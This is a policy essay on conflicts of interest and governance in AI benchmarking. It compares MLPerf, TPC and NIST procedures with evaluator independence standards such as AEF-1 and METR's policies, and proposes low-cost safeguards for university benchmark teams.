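Under MLPerf's 2024 rules, submitters test their own machines and upload their code, logs and a description of each machine by a common deadline. Half an hour later they receive a summary of everyone's results, which the public doesn't see for another 26 days. In the first week, each submitter must review at least one other submission. Objections are made under the objector's name and must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. In the second week, the submitter responds and a review committee considers the objection. The third week is for corrections.

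The committee includes a representative of every submitter. It tries to reach "grudging consensus" and votes if it can't. Each submitting organisation has one vote, even on a complaint against itself. Under the rules, the committee works by "balance of interests rather than by avoiding conflict of interest". Organisers who haven't submitted anything vote only to break a tie. If none of them is able and willing, a random number generator decides.

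This works because a company's inflated score hurts its rivals, whose engineers know which tricks to look for. Those engineers also have some reason to be fair, since the companies they accuse will be reviewing submissions too. The committee can overlook a fault that changes performance by less than 2%, provided the submitter fixes it next time. In the training benchmarks, companies can also adopt a rival's settings before the final deadline if they declare it, which reduces the advantage of having the largest team to tune a machine. Academic teams that compare AI agents rarely give submitters a similar chance to improve a poor setup.

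MLPerf's benchmarks for running models also have an audit. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) allows auditors to examine anything they find suspicious and requires a report that includes the submitter's responses. MLPerf relies on rivals to check results before publication, and any MLCommons member can still challenge a result afterwards. If a group of at least four MLPerf chairs thinks the challenge has merit, it appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest.

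Outsiders see little of this because the committee keeps its discussions and votes confidential, and MLPerf later deletes the private copy of the submissions. Companies also have 19 days after seeing the first summary of results to withdraw some or all of their results. A company could use that time to withdraw a machine that performed worse than a rival's, which would distort the published results much as private variants can on Arena.

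Universities have more influence over the design of MLPerf's tests than over disputes about scores. An advisory board usually reviews each proposed benchmark, and working groups try to get opinions from people who aren't submitting, who can be academics. But a university that helps write a benchmark without submitting a machine has no ordinary vote on whether a company broke the rules.

### Certified auditors at the TPC

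The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) is a nonprofit that develops benchmarks for databases and other data systems. Its members are mostly technology companies. A company runs the test on its own system, and for many of the benchmarks an auditor must certify the result before publication. TPC certifies each auditor individually (TPC, 2024). Candidates normally take an exam with a pass mark of 85%, work under an existing auditor and are interviewed before TPC's members vote on them. New auditors pledge to work independently.

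The company being audited chooses the auditor from TPC's list, negotiates the fee and pays it directly, so a strict auditor could lose business to a lenient one. Auditors must keep what they learn confidential until the company files its result. TPC encourages companies to let auditors discuss any rule-breaking they find, even if the company never publishes a score, but leaves the decision to the company.

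Rivals provide a second check. Any TPC member can challenge a published result during a review period, which lasted 60 days for an older benchmark described in TPC's *Disclosure Requirements*. A company can't end the review by withdrawing its result. Members can also vote to remove an auditor's certification, which gives auditors a reason to avoid a reputation for leniency.

TPC's handling of complaints is less reassuring. A five-person Steering Committee investigates alleged breaches of TPC policies, and committee members can vote on cases involving their own companies. Three members make a quorum, so if only three attend, two votes can carry a motion, and one could come from the accused company. The full membership makes the final decision. Fines for a major breach run from $500 to $2,000, or up to $10,000 for a company with another major breach of the publicity rules in the previous four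 years. These sums are small for a company selling expensive servers. It may worry more about bad publicity or about expulsion, which needs a two-thirds vote.

TPC has a special policy for companies that test a competitor's product, because such a tester "does not benefit from achieving the best possible result". The normal rules apply if the competitor agrees; otherwise the test goes through a separate review procedure. Academic teams nearly always test other people's products. When Meta's researchers ran three rivals' models for *ProgramBench*, they had no commercial reason to get the best results from them. Letting developers comment on the settings before publication would reduce this problem without giving them a veto.

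### The dispute with Nvidia

In January 2021 TPC publicly accused the chipmaker Nvidia of breaking TPC's rules. According to Datanami's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021), Nvidia had announced in June 2020 that its machines had "shattered" a big-data benchmark called TPCx-BB. Nvidia reported a speed 19.5 times the previous record on the larger of two datasets, but it had not submitted an official result.

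Nvidia's engineers rewrote the TPCx-BB benchmark's queries in Python so that they would run on the company's graphics chips. Chris Elford, who chaired the TPCx-BB subcommittee, said Nvidia should have cleared the changes with TPC first. He also understood that Nvidia had reported only one of the test's three main parts, leaving out the time needed to load the data and the speed when many queries run at once. Elford said the announcement would have been fine if Nvidia had explained these differences. Nvidia denied wrongdoing. It said that its figures accurately reflected the benefit of its chips and that it was working with TPC on an official submission.

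Elford worked for Intel, one of Nvidia's competitors, so his employer stood to gain if customers ignored the result. But nobody had to trust him, because other people could check what Nvidia had published against the benchmark's rules. The timing was weaker, because TPC's public statement came nearly seven months after the announcement, when many customers had probably already seen the claim.

TPC could object because it controls the use of its name. Anyone who publishes results from a modified TPC benchmark has to label it "Derived from" the original and state that the results aren't comparable with official ones. Academic teams usually have no such rule, so OpenAI, for example, could report its partial SWE-bench Verified scores under the benchmark's ordinary name.

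### A public body as referee

A benchmark can also be run by an organization that doesn't compete with the submitters or take their money. Since 1992 NIST has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which tests search systems. NIST gives companies and university groups the same documents and search topics, and they run their own systems and send back ranked lists of documents. NIST then combines the top results from many lists, asks human assessors which of these documents are relevant, and scores every system against those judgements. Participants agree not to use the results in advertising.

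NIST doesn't sell a search engine, so it has less to gain from a particular ranking than an MLPerf submitter or an auditor paid by a company. A small university group doesn't need a vote or a large staff to get the same treatment as a big company. The advertising ban also removes much of the temptation to manipulate scores, though AI companies that compete for publicity might refuse to take part under it.

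Public evaluators have limits too. NIST can run only as many tests as its budget allows, and its staff may not know a commercial system's tricks as well as a rival's engineers do. TREC participants run their own systems, so NIST has to trust their accounts of how they produced the results. NIST avoids this problem in its newer programme for AI models by running the models itself.

### Where balance fails

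Limiting each organisation to one vote doesn't stop allies from voting together. Suppose 15 companies submit to a round of MLPerf, and eight of them sell machines built around the same company's chips. MLPerf's rule against double voting covers parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates, but not customers. If the eight believed a strict ruling would hurt sales of those chips, they could outvote the other seven.

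Large companies can also send more people. MLPerf's schedule has six committee meetings in three weeks, and participants also review a competitor's code and answer objections. A chipmaker can assign several engineers to this work, while a university group might have one doctoral student who also has to finish a thesis.

Fees keep out some groups altogether. For its more demanding benchmarks, TPC charges $1,250 to file a result, or $2,500 for non-members, with a separate fee for each system model. A non-member university publishing official results for ten systems would owe $25,000, before paying an auditor. TPC's simpler benchmarks cost $500 or $750 a result. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, only members and approved test partners can submit results for review. Others can use the benchmarks but must describe their results as unverified. ANSI, by contrast, forbids undue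 financial barriers, and the organisations it accredits can't make a committee vote depend on membership.

An interest that all the members share is the hardest problem to fix. Submitters have good reason to expose a rival's faulty code, but much less reason to oppose a rule that lets everyone withdraw disappointing results. If the leading AI developers jointly ran a benchmark of their models, they would probably catch one another cheating, but they might still agree to leave out a kind of task on which all their models did badly.

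ANSI's balance categories include users as well as producers. Most of the companies that vote on MLPerf's disputes would count as producers, so the committee would fail ANSI's ordinary test of balance, though MLPerf isn't an ANSI standard and doesn't have to pass it. An academic team that wanted submitters to review its benchmark could improve balance by giving some of the votes to people who buy or use AI models and to researchers with no model in the ranking.

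The table below compares these arrangements with the medical rules and with common practice in AI benchmark papers. The last column is a generalisation from papers such as *SWE-bench*, *ProgramBench* and *τ²-Bench*, and conference requirements vary.

| | Clinical trials | Standards bodies and benchmark consortia | Typical academic AI benchmark papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is declared | Grants, fees, stock, patents and the funder's role | Employer and backers at IEEE; relevant patents at the IETF; outside funding of committee members at ANSI | Authors' affiliations and often grants; rarely shares or consulting fees |
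| Look-back period | 36 months for journals; 12 months for payments under the US university rule | Usually no fixed period; IEEE counts past and future support for the work in question | Usually none |
| In-kind support | Journals ask about equipment and services; the university rule can miss gifts to a laboratory | IEEE counts any material support for taking part | Some papers thank companies for credits, often without giving amounts |
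| Recusal | A university can take a researcher off the affected tasks | MLPerf and TPC's Steering Committee let members vote on their own cases; the IETF keeps out people who can't disclose a patent | No usual procedure |
| Outside check | Trial registries, monitoring committees and FDA audits | Public comment, appeals and accreditation audits at ANSI; rivals' challenges and audits at MLPerf and TPC | Anyone with enough computing can rerun a public test, but not a held-out one |
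| Penalty | Suspended funding, rejected data or a finding of misconduct | Loss of voting rights, suspension, fines or loss of accreditation | Usually only damage to the authors' reputation |

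## Rules AI evaluators and conferences have written for themselves

AI benchmark papers rarely disclose their authors' shareholdings or consulting fees, and no regulator can require it. Conferences and universities have some rules, and in December 2025 a group of AI evaluation organisations published a standard. The people who wrote these rules all want evaluators to be independent of the companies they assess, but they disagree about what independence means.

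### What academics have to declare

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring the final version of each paper to declare funding and competing interests. Funding means financial support for the work itself, and competing interests are related financial activities outside it. A consulting fee from a company that the benchmark ranks could therefore belong in the declaration, even if the fee didn't fund the benchmark. Reviewers read an anonymous version without the declaration, because a funder's name could reveal who wrote the paper. They may then recommend a benchmark without knowing who paid for it.

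The Association for Computational Linguistics had no such requirement for the papers Bosten and Kleinberg studied, the latest of which are from 2024. Any conference that asks only about "funding" leaves authors to decide whether computing credits count. The medical journals' form avoids this by listing gifts of equipment and services separately. A conference could do the same by adding a line for credits, free tokens and early access.

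Universities have their own conflict-of-interest policies, which apply even when a conference doesn't ask for disclosure. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) defines a conflict as any situation in which financial or other personal considerations could compromise a researcher's judgement, but it requires staff to avoid or mitigate only financial conflicts, whether real or perceived. A professor with a consulting contract at a ranked company would therefore have to act on the conflict. A close friendship with the company's head could also meet the definition, but the professor might not have to act on it.

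### What counts as independence

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, instead writes that outside assessments can add "methodological independence". The phrase would ordinarily mean choosing one's own tests and drawing one's own conclusions, which an evaluator could do even if the company funded it entirely.

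An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked for METR, which accepts no payment from AI companies, but they based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could find gaps in its reasoning but had no measurements of their own to compare with it.

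Neither meaning covers who decides what the public gets to read. Three of the assessments that METR published between June and November 2026 had different terms on this. In June, METR (2026) began its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a "note on independence", which disclosed that METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post, which gave OpenAI a veto over publication.

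Anthropic could also veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made small changes to wording and method after Anthropic commented but changed none of its conclusions. This is only partly reassuring, because an unused veto can still influence a draft. The evaluator knows that a harsher draft might never be published, and a list of redactions doesn't show what the evaluator chose not to write.

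The terms were better for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended on the missing material. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project for just over eleven weeks, and they held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

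METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, but they still have to take much of the argument on trust. A university team that runs public models on public questions avoids this problem because it can publish everything it saw.

Readers probably care whether a company has the right to review a paper. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, that right lowered trust more than a consulting fee did. A definition of independence that mentions shares and money but not publication rights would miss it.

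### AEF-1 and its checklist

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of 12 organisations that assess AI systems or work on how to oversee them. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a nonprofit AI research group, founded and chairs the forum. On 4 December 2025, the forum published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, to which METR contributed.

AEF-1 includes a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation. It requires that the system provider, meaning the company being assessed, has not exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must also have clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, including any equity stake that one of the provider's competitors holds in the evaluator. On the checklist, evaluators also report whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously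 works for the provider or a direct competitor.

A standard like this means that evaluators don't each have to invent their own definition, and the checklist puts the answers in the same place every time. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio have begun to use it. But the evaluators complete the checklist themselves, and organisations that will have to meet the standard helped write it. ANSI would expect a committee writing such a standard to also include people who rely on evaluations.

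In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how that should happen. The letter goes further than AEF-1's condition on control. No frontier AI company, whether or not it is the one under assessment, should own or govern the evaluator. The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with these companies, and should refuse any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

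The letter also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control over what they publish, and for companies to redact only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. OpenAI's right to approve METR's June post would not meet that standard. The letter might permit Anthropic's redactions in November if they expire, because information that could help a rival developer sounds like intellectual property. More than 200 people have signed the letter, including many professors, but their signatures do not bind any company.

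### METR's reasonable-person test

METR has a separate conflict-of-interest policy, under which it says it will mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes the policy's central test. METR writes down the full details of any potential conflict among the staff on an assessment, and what those staff did, then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

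METR's test is close to Thompson's test for a conflict of interest, and it catches ties that a fixed list would miss. Suppose the doctoral student who looks after a university leaderboard left OpenAI eight months ago and is now interviewing at Anthropic. The truthful answer to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment is "No", because she works for neither company. Under METR's test, her team would write down her past job at OpenAI, her interviews at Anthropic and her role on the leaderboard. Many readers would trust the ranking less if she decides which answers the scoring script accepts, but few would if she only maintains the website.

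The test relies on insiders to imagine what outsiders would think, and people who know their colleagues to be honest will probably underestimate outsiders' doubts. A team could address this by showing the written details to a few outsiders and asking what they think. As quoted, the test also covers only the ties of individual staff, so it could miss a company's veto or a donor's investments.

### Recent employers and future ones

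Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of Meta's research funding, published two critiques of the forum in late 2026. The first, on 28 November, was about its members' funders and staff. People involved in the project then pointed him to AEF-1, and on 3 December he published the second, arguing that the standard is full of loopholes. He thinks the forum ignored decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, and he counts about a third as self-citations.

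Bak-Coleman's best criticism is that the checklist's employment question doesn't cover past employment. He illustrates this with three people. One evaluator on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the checklist in that report doesn't mention his old job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the company's safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.

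None of these examples shows that a tie changed a finding. In the first, METR seems to have disclosed the job talks, since Bak-Coleman's source for them is the disclosures section of METR's report. The checklist answer was literally true but would mislead readers who relied on it without reading the full report. Disclosure looks worse in the other two cases, because Bak-Coleman traced the earlier work through the two men's personal websites, where few readers of an evaluation would look.

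AEF-1 arguably doesn't permit concealment in any of the three cases, because it has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts. But its checklist should still ask about them, since its purpose is to remind people of ties they might overlook or persuade themselves don't matter. Medical journals replaced authors' own judgement with a list of specific questions for much the same reason. The forum could fix the checklist by adding questions about the past three years and about any job under discussion.

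### Competitors as owners

AEF-1's condition on control applies only to the company under assessment. The condition would therefore allow Anthropic to control an organisation that evaluates OpenAI, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake Anthropic held. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026.

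Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements confirm the investment and the agreement to assess OpenAI, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. The forum's later letter would bar Anthropic from owning or governing an embedded evaluator, but a small shareholding might not count as either.

OpenAI chose Goodfire and can drop it if the assessments seem unfair. Companies on an academic leaderboard have less protection, since a benchmark team can rank their models without their consent. If a university group had a similar tie to Anthropic and tested GPT-6.2 Astra with a poor scaffold, OpenAI could complain but couldn't replace the group. Benchmark teams therefore have more reason than embedded assessors to treat a tie to one company as relevant to all its rivals' scores.

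### Relatives, friends and shared offices

Bak-Coleman opens his second piece with a fable in which an AI company's co-founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an organisation to evaluate the company. A charity run by their father, who has considered investing in the company, pays for it. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. The brother also worries that a harsh report would cost him future invitations. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this.

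Medicine's rules would cover only part of this. The US university rule counts the interests of a researcher's spouse and dependent children, so it would also miss the sister's shares. A rule that covered every relative would need a cutoff for distant ones, and evaluators may not know what their relatives own. METR's test handles this better, because hardly any reader would need a definition to distrust the evaluator in the fable.

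*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the legal independence test for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

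That comparison may be right, but SE Gyges doesn't connect any such relationship to a particular assessment. Accountancy also has many more qualified people than AI evaluation. If AI evaluators excluded everyone with friends at a leading developer, they would lose many of the people who understand the systems. Excluding people only from assessing a close friend's work would be more practical, and METR could record each time it did so.

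### The next invitation

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address influence through future access. An evaluator that hopes to test the next unreleased model is in much the same position as a team that has to reapply for credits. METR has acknowledged that its reliance on good relationships affected how it designed one project.

Declaring a reliance on companies for early access does little to address the problem, because every evaluator with that access has the same tie. In its letter, the forum asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but it doesn't ask companies to promise to invite the same evaluator back. SE Gyges puts the problem more strongly, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

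The remedy would have to come from someone other than the evaluator or the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body assign auditors to companies, so that auditors wouldn't depend on those companies for their next job. The memo overstates its case when it claims that AI safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests and on assessors they select, since anyone with an API key can test a released model. University teams shouldn't lightly give up this ability to test without a company's invitation, which they need only to publish scores on launch day or to test a model before its public release.

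### Donors who own shares

Bak-Coleman's first critique is that wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support organisations evaluating those companies, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, one of the organisations he discusses, previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked for Longview Philanthropy. METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its supporters. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures".

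METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but such a rule doesn't cover former executives or outside investors. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which supports METR, and METR has run a pilot assessment with Google DeepMind. To judge this tie, a reader would need to know what stake, if any, Schmidt still has in Google. The tie is not evidence that Schmidt has tried to influence METR or that his financial interests affect what its staff write.

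Bak-Coleman expects the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that his concern is the structure and how the public sees it, not anyone's motives. That makes his argument hard to refute, but it is difficult to apply because nearly every large fortune includes technology shares, if only through an index fund. A rule against all such donors would leave evaluators with little besides public money.

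The strongest reply is that a donor's shares don't make an evaluator richer, so they could matter only if the evaluator feared losing the donor or the donor interfered. If an evaluator has a budget of $20 million, losing a foundation that gives $1 million would cut it by 5%, while losing one that gives $12 million would cut it by 60%. METR's "About" page lists many donors, including foundations, individuals and a government institute, but not how much each gave. Publishing the amounts would help readers more than a longer list of names.

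The direction of any bias is also unclear. Many of the charities Bak-Coleman describes exist to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so an evaluator that wanted to please them might exaggerate a model's dangers instead of hiding them, which would be unlikely to raise the value of the donor's shares. Readers would have good reason to know about either pressure. But a consulting fee from a ranked company gives a clearer incentive than a gift from a foundation whose founder once invested in such a company, so a small team should deal with the fee first.

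### Which rules suit a university group

A university benchmark team could adopt METR's test almost unchanged. The test takes one meeting and a page of notes, and it suits a group whose members have very different roles. The rule against payment that depends on the findings is as easy to adopt, since it needs only a sentence in a grant agreement. AEF-1's employment question would also work if it covered the past three years and any current talks about future jobs, since many doctoral students in machine learning spend a summer at an AI company.

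Some of the letter's conditions need adjusting for universities. No AI company owns a public university, so the rule on ownership would rarely apply, but the ban on "other significant commercial business" could apply to almost any university. A university may buy chatbot subscriptions for thousands of students and license patents to the same supplier without the benchmark team knowing about either. The ban would make more sense if it applied to the team and its department, and the team listed any large university-wide contracts it knows about.

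Other conditions assume that the evaluator is a professional organisation. The forum's letter calls for evaluators to have the access of senior employees, direct communication with company boards and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. METR's Anthropic assessment alone took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. A doctoral student would have to take that time from a thesis. METR's *Updates* report that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than 1,700 times the $40,000 cost of HAL's evaluation.

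METR also advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI laboratories, which helps its staff turn down job offers. No university can pay a student that much. But a tenured professor can publish an unflattering ranking without risking their salary, and may be freer to do so than the head of a small nonprofit.

A university group can also avoid most questions about editorial control by testing models after release. As an ordinary customer, it would have no non-disclosure agreement to sign and no draft to submit for approval. If it accepts early access so that it can publish on launch day, the company will probably ask for a right to review the results. The group could then insist on at least METR's November terms, which allow the team to disclose every redaction and whether its conclusions depend on the missing material.

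## Safeguards a small university group can afford

A professor with three doctoral students has nobody to spare for compliance work, but the group can still protect a benchmark fairly well with about two working days per person a year. The table ranks nine safeguards by how much protection they give for the effort. "Existing" means that an evaluator, benchmark team or university already does something very similar. "Proposal" means that the rule is new or adapts one from another field. The hours cover the whole group's first year, and most are rough guesses.

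| Rank | Safeguard | Status | Rough cost | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A protocol fixed and dated before results | Existing | 20 hours | Every group |
| 2 | Contract terms to refuse | Existing | 4 hours per agreement | Every group |
| 3 | The same attempts, limits and access for every submitter | Proposal | 4 hours, plus API fees | Every group |
| 4 | A public register of ties | Proposal | 16 hours | Every group |
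| 5 | A rule for internships and job offers | Proposal | 4 hours per case | Every group |
| 6 | Labelled own entries and recusal | Existing | 2 hours | Every group |
| 7 | A dated corrections log | Existing | 12 hours | Every group |
| 8 | An outside rerun of a sample | Proposal | 10 hours and $400 to $1,300 | Groups that rank a sponsor |
| 9 | A held-out set that another university keeps and scores | Proposal | 30 hours, or about 180 if it also writes the tasks | Groups that rank a sponsor |

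### The minimum for every group

A dated protocol is a plan that a team publishes before it has any results, like a clinical trial registration. It comes first among the safeguards because it limits what the team can change to suit a sponsor, even if the team forgets to declare that sponsor. The protocol should cover every choice that could affect a score, including the token limit and the rule for ties. A free registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) will record the date.

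Some teams already record their plans and disclose later changes. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers put their predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts into one file per test and recorded its SHA-256 hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. If they find a flaw later, they publish a new version and flag the results that used it. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what models leave out of medical answers, lists its departures from its Open Science Framework (OSF) plan in a table. The plan excluded empty replies, but the researchers scored GPT-5.2's empty replies as omissions. They also reported the registered analysis, in which the predicted result held for five of the six models and narrowly missed significance for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08).

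A team could still cheat by testing today's models in private and registering a plan that suits the result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to run the analysis on the next suitable model that a company releases. They tried 11 setups on 20 models, using two tasks with known true answers. When a setup produced a false result on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. They also provide a template for AsPredicted, another free registry.

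Thomas and colleagues' method protects a benchmark less well against favouritism towards one company. A scoring script that suits a sponsor's current model may also suit its next one, because the two probably format their answers alike. When the researchers looked at one provider's models at a time, the protection fell to as little as 50%.

The group should also refuse any contract that requires it to keep the sponsor's name secret, gives the sponsor ownership of the test items, or lets the sponsor veto publication. Epoch accepted the first two terms for FrontierMath. A short clause could replace all three: "The company may point out factual errors within ten working days. It may not delay, edit or stop publication. The team owns the test items and may name the company at any time."

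UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* sets similar terms for the school's assessments of clinical systems. Applicants pay a fee that doesn't depend on a favourable finding, and they can correct facts but have no control over ratings or conclusions. SecureBio, the biosecurity evaluator, lets developers identify confidential business information in a draft but doesn't let them redact unfavourable results.

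A small group usually can't negotiate a company's standard terms, so someone has to read them before the group accepts credits or buys access. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) checked the public terms of every provider it used, found one that prohibited benchmarking, and withheld that provider's name and all of its raw output. Even under a good contract, a company can decline to renew its support after a bad result.

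Sponsored credits should not give a model more attempts than the others get. The group should run every model only as many times as it can afford to run the models nobody sponsors, and leave any spare credits unspent. Every model gets the same token limit, time limit and number of retries, and the group slows all its requests to the lowest rate limit any company allows. If a company offers early access, the group can test the model but should wait for the public release before ranking it. Every developer should also get the same few days to comment on the settings.

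*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a stricter version, an occasional exam with public rules and budgets. Developers commit to a version of their model before the problems are revealed, and the organisers run every model with the same software. A group of four probably couldn't stage such an event, but it can publish its budget per model and run every model with the same software. Identical settings may still suit some models better than others.

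If equal treatment costs too much, the group can use fewer tasks. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The same cut would reduce the $14,400 bill in the earlier example to between about $4,300 and $8,100. Even on unfamiliar scaffolds, the best selection method put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. It was much worse at predicting the full benchmark score, so a group that uses it should publish ranks and say that the scores aren't comparable with full runs.

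The public register lists each member's ties to AI companies over the past 36 months, with the company, date, approximate amount and the member's role in the benchmark. It covers grants, fees, shares, jobs and gifts. The group records credits at published prices, listing the amounts granted and used separately. The ranking page should link to the register beside the scores, where readers will see it. The FDA estimates that its own forms take one hour when there is nothing to disclose and five hours when there is. On that basis, a group with two members who have ties to disclose and two who have none would need 12 hours, plus an hour each quarter for updates.

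The register should also include interests that haven't yet produced income. *AusClinBench* (2026), a one-person benchmark of Australian clinical policy, had no outside funding, but its author declared that his consultancy could sell advice on clinical AI and might benefit from the attention. A register won't show interests that people leave out. It is also poorly suited to political and ideological convictions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends disclosure and recusal for financial conflicts but concedes that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain.

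Once a team member has a first job interview with a model developer, they shouldn't write tasks, choose settings, mark answers or see held-out questions. This rule should apply to rivals' models as well as that developer's, and should also cover internships and the professor's own consulting. If the talks fail, the member can return for the next release.

Students who don't want their supervisor to know they are job-hunting could tell somebody outside the group, such as the department's director of graduate studies, who would tell the supervisor only which work to reassign. When the group publishes a ranking, it should name the company and describe what the student did. The rule can't cover students who haven't applied anywhere but hope to work for one of the ranked companies, and that may be most students in machine learning.

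If the group ranks its own system, it should label the system as its own in the same row as the score, so that any screenshot of the score includes the label. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) recommends that different organisations train and evaluate models. A group of four can't do that, but anyone who built the system can stay out of decisions about its score. UMass Chan's measures for people with relevant conflicts include recusal, reassignment and additional review. If all four members built the system, they should leave it unranked until another group has scored it.

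The corrections log records the date of each change, who reported the fault, and every model's score before and after. SecureBio publishes errata to its reports and promises a time-stamped log of changes to its practices. Stenstrom and colleagues never change an answer key after seeing a vendor's response. This prevents favouritism but can leave known mistakes in place until the next version. A small group could instead correct the key at once and rescore every model.

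Rescoring doesn't help if the team looks for answer-key mistakes only in the questions its sponsor's model failed. It will find wrong keys that lowered the model's score but miss those that raised it. For each model, the team should check equal numbers of answers marked right and answers marked wrong.

### When a sponsor is also ranked

The safeguards so far mostly rely on the group to follow its own rules. When a company that supports the group also appears in the ranking, someone outside the group should check the scores. Researchers often rerun one another's benchmarks, but here the group would arrange the rerun before publication.

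After the team has finalized its results, an outside group can run 100 randomly chosen tasks on the sponsor's best model and its closest rivals. The group pays for its own API account, because using a separate account could reveal whether a company has given the team's account special treatment. Ndzomga reports a median cost of $3.26 a task for agents on SWE-bench Verified, so running 100 tasks on four models would cost about $1,300. At $1 a task, it would cost $400.

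Rerunning a sample of 100 tasks can detect only a large error in a sponsor's score. Suppose chance alone changes the result on 20% of tasks from one run to the next. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then √(0.20 / 100), or about 4.5 percentage points. The rerun would probably reveal a 15-point inflation but could easily miss a three-point one.

Reviewing transcripts is cheaper than rerunning a benchmark and can catch faults that a rerun with the same script would miss, such as a faulty scoring rule. Kapoor and colleagues published all their agent logs, a total of 2.5 billion tokens. With such logs, an outside student could hide the models' names and regrade 100 answers in about a day, with no API fees. Neither a transcript review nor a rerun checks the choice of tasks.

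A held-out set gives some protection if a company has seen or trained on the public tasks. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark of computer architecture questions, keeps a private set, and researchers must submit their models for testing on it before they can join the leaderboard. However, its own team holds the answers, and a member of such a team who later interns at a ranked company could bring the answers with them.

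Under the proposal, a second university would keep the questions, run the models and send back only the total scores. It should also write the questions, following the benchmark's published specification, because the benchmark team would remember any questions it had written itself. Writing 100 questions at 90 minutes each would take 150 hours, which is why this safeguard comes last in the table. Two groups could split the work fairly by writing and keeping each other's questions. The register would also have to include the second university's ties.

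A second university that can't run the models can still hold the benchmark's answers. *DEP* (2026) describes software that leaves the answers and the scoring code on the benchmark's own server, so whoever runs the models sees only the questions. Its developers tried it with 12 models on 10 benchmarks in January 2026.

Testing a company's model still requires sending the questions to that company. *AusClinBench* turned off data collection for every API call but ran three models through a subscription that lacked this setting, and it acknowledges that the held-out questions sent that way were unprotected. The second university should use paid access whose terms rule out training on the questions, and replace any questions it sends another way.

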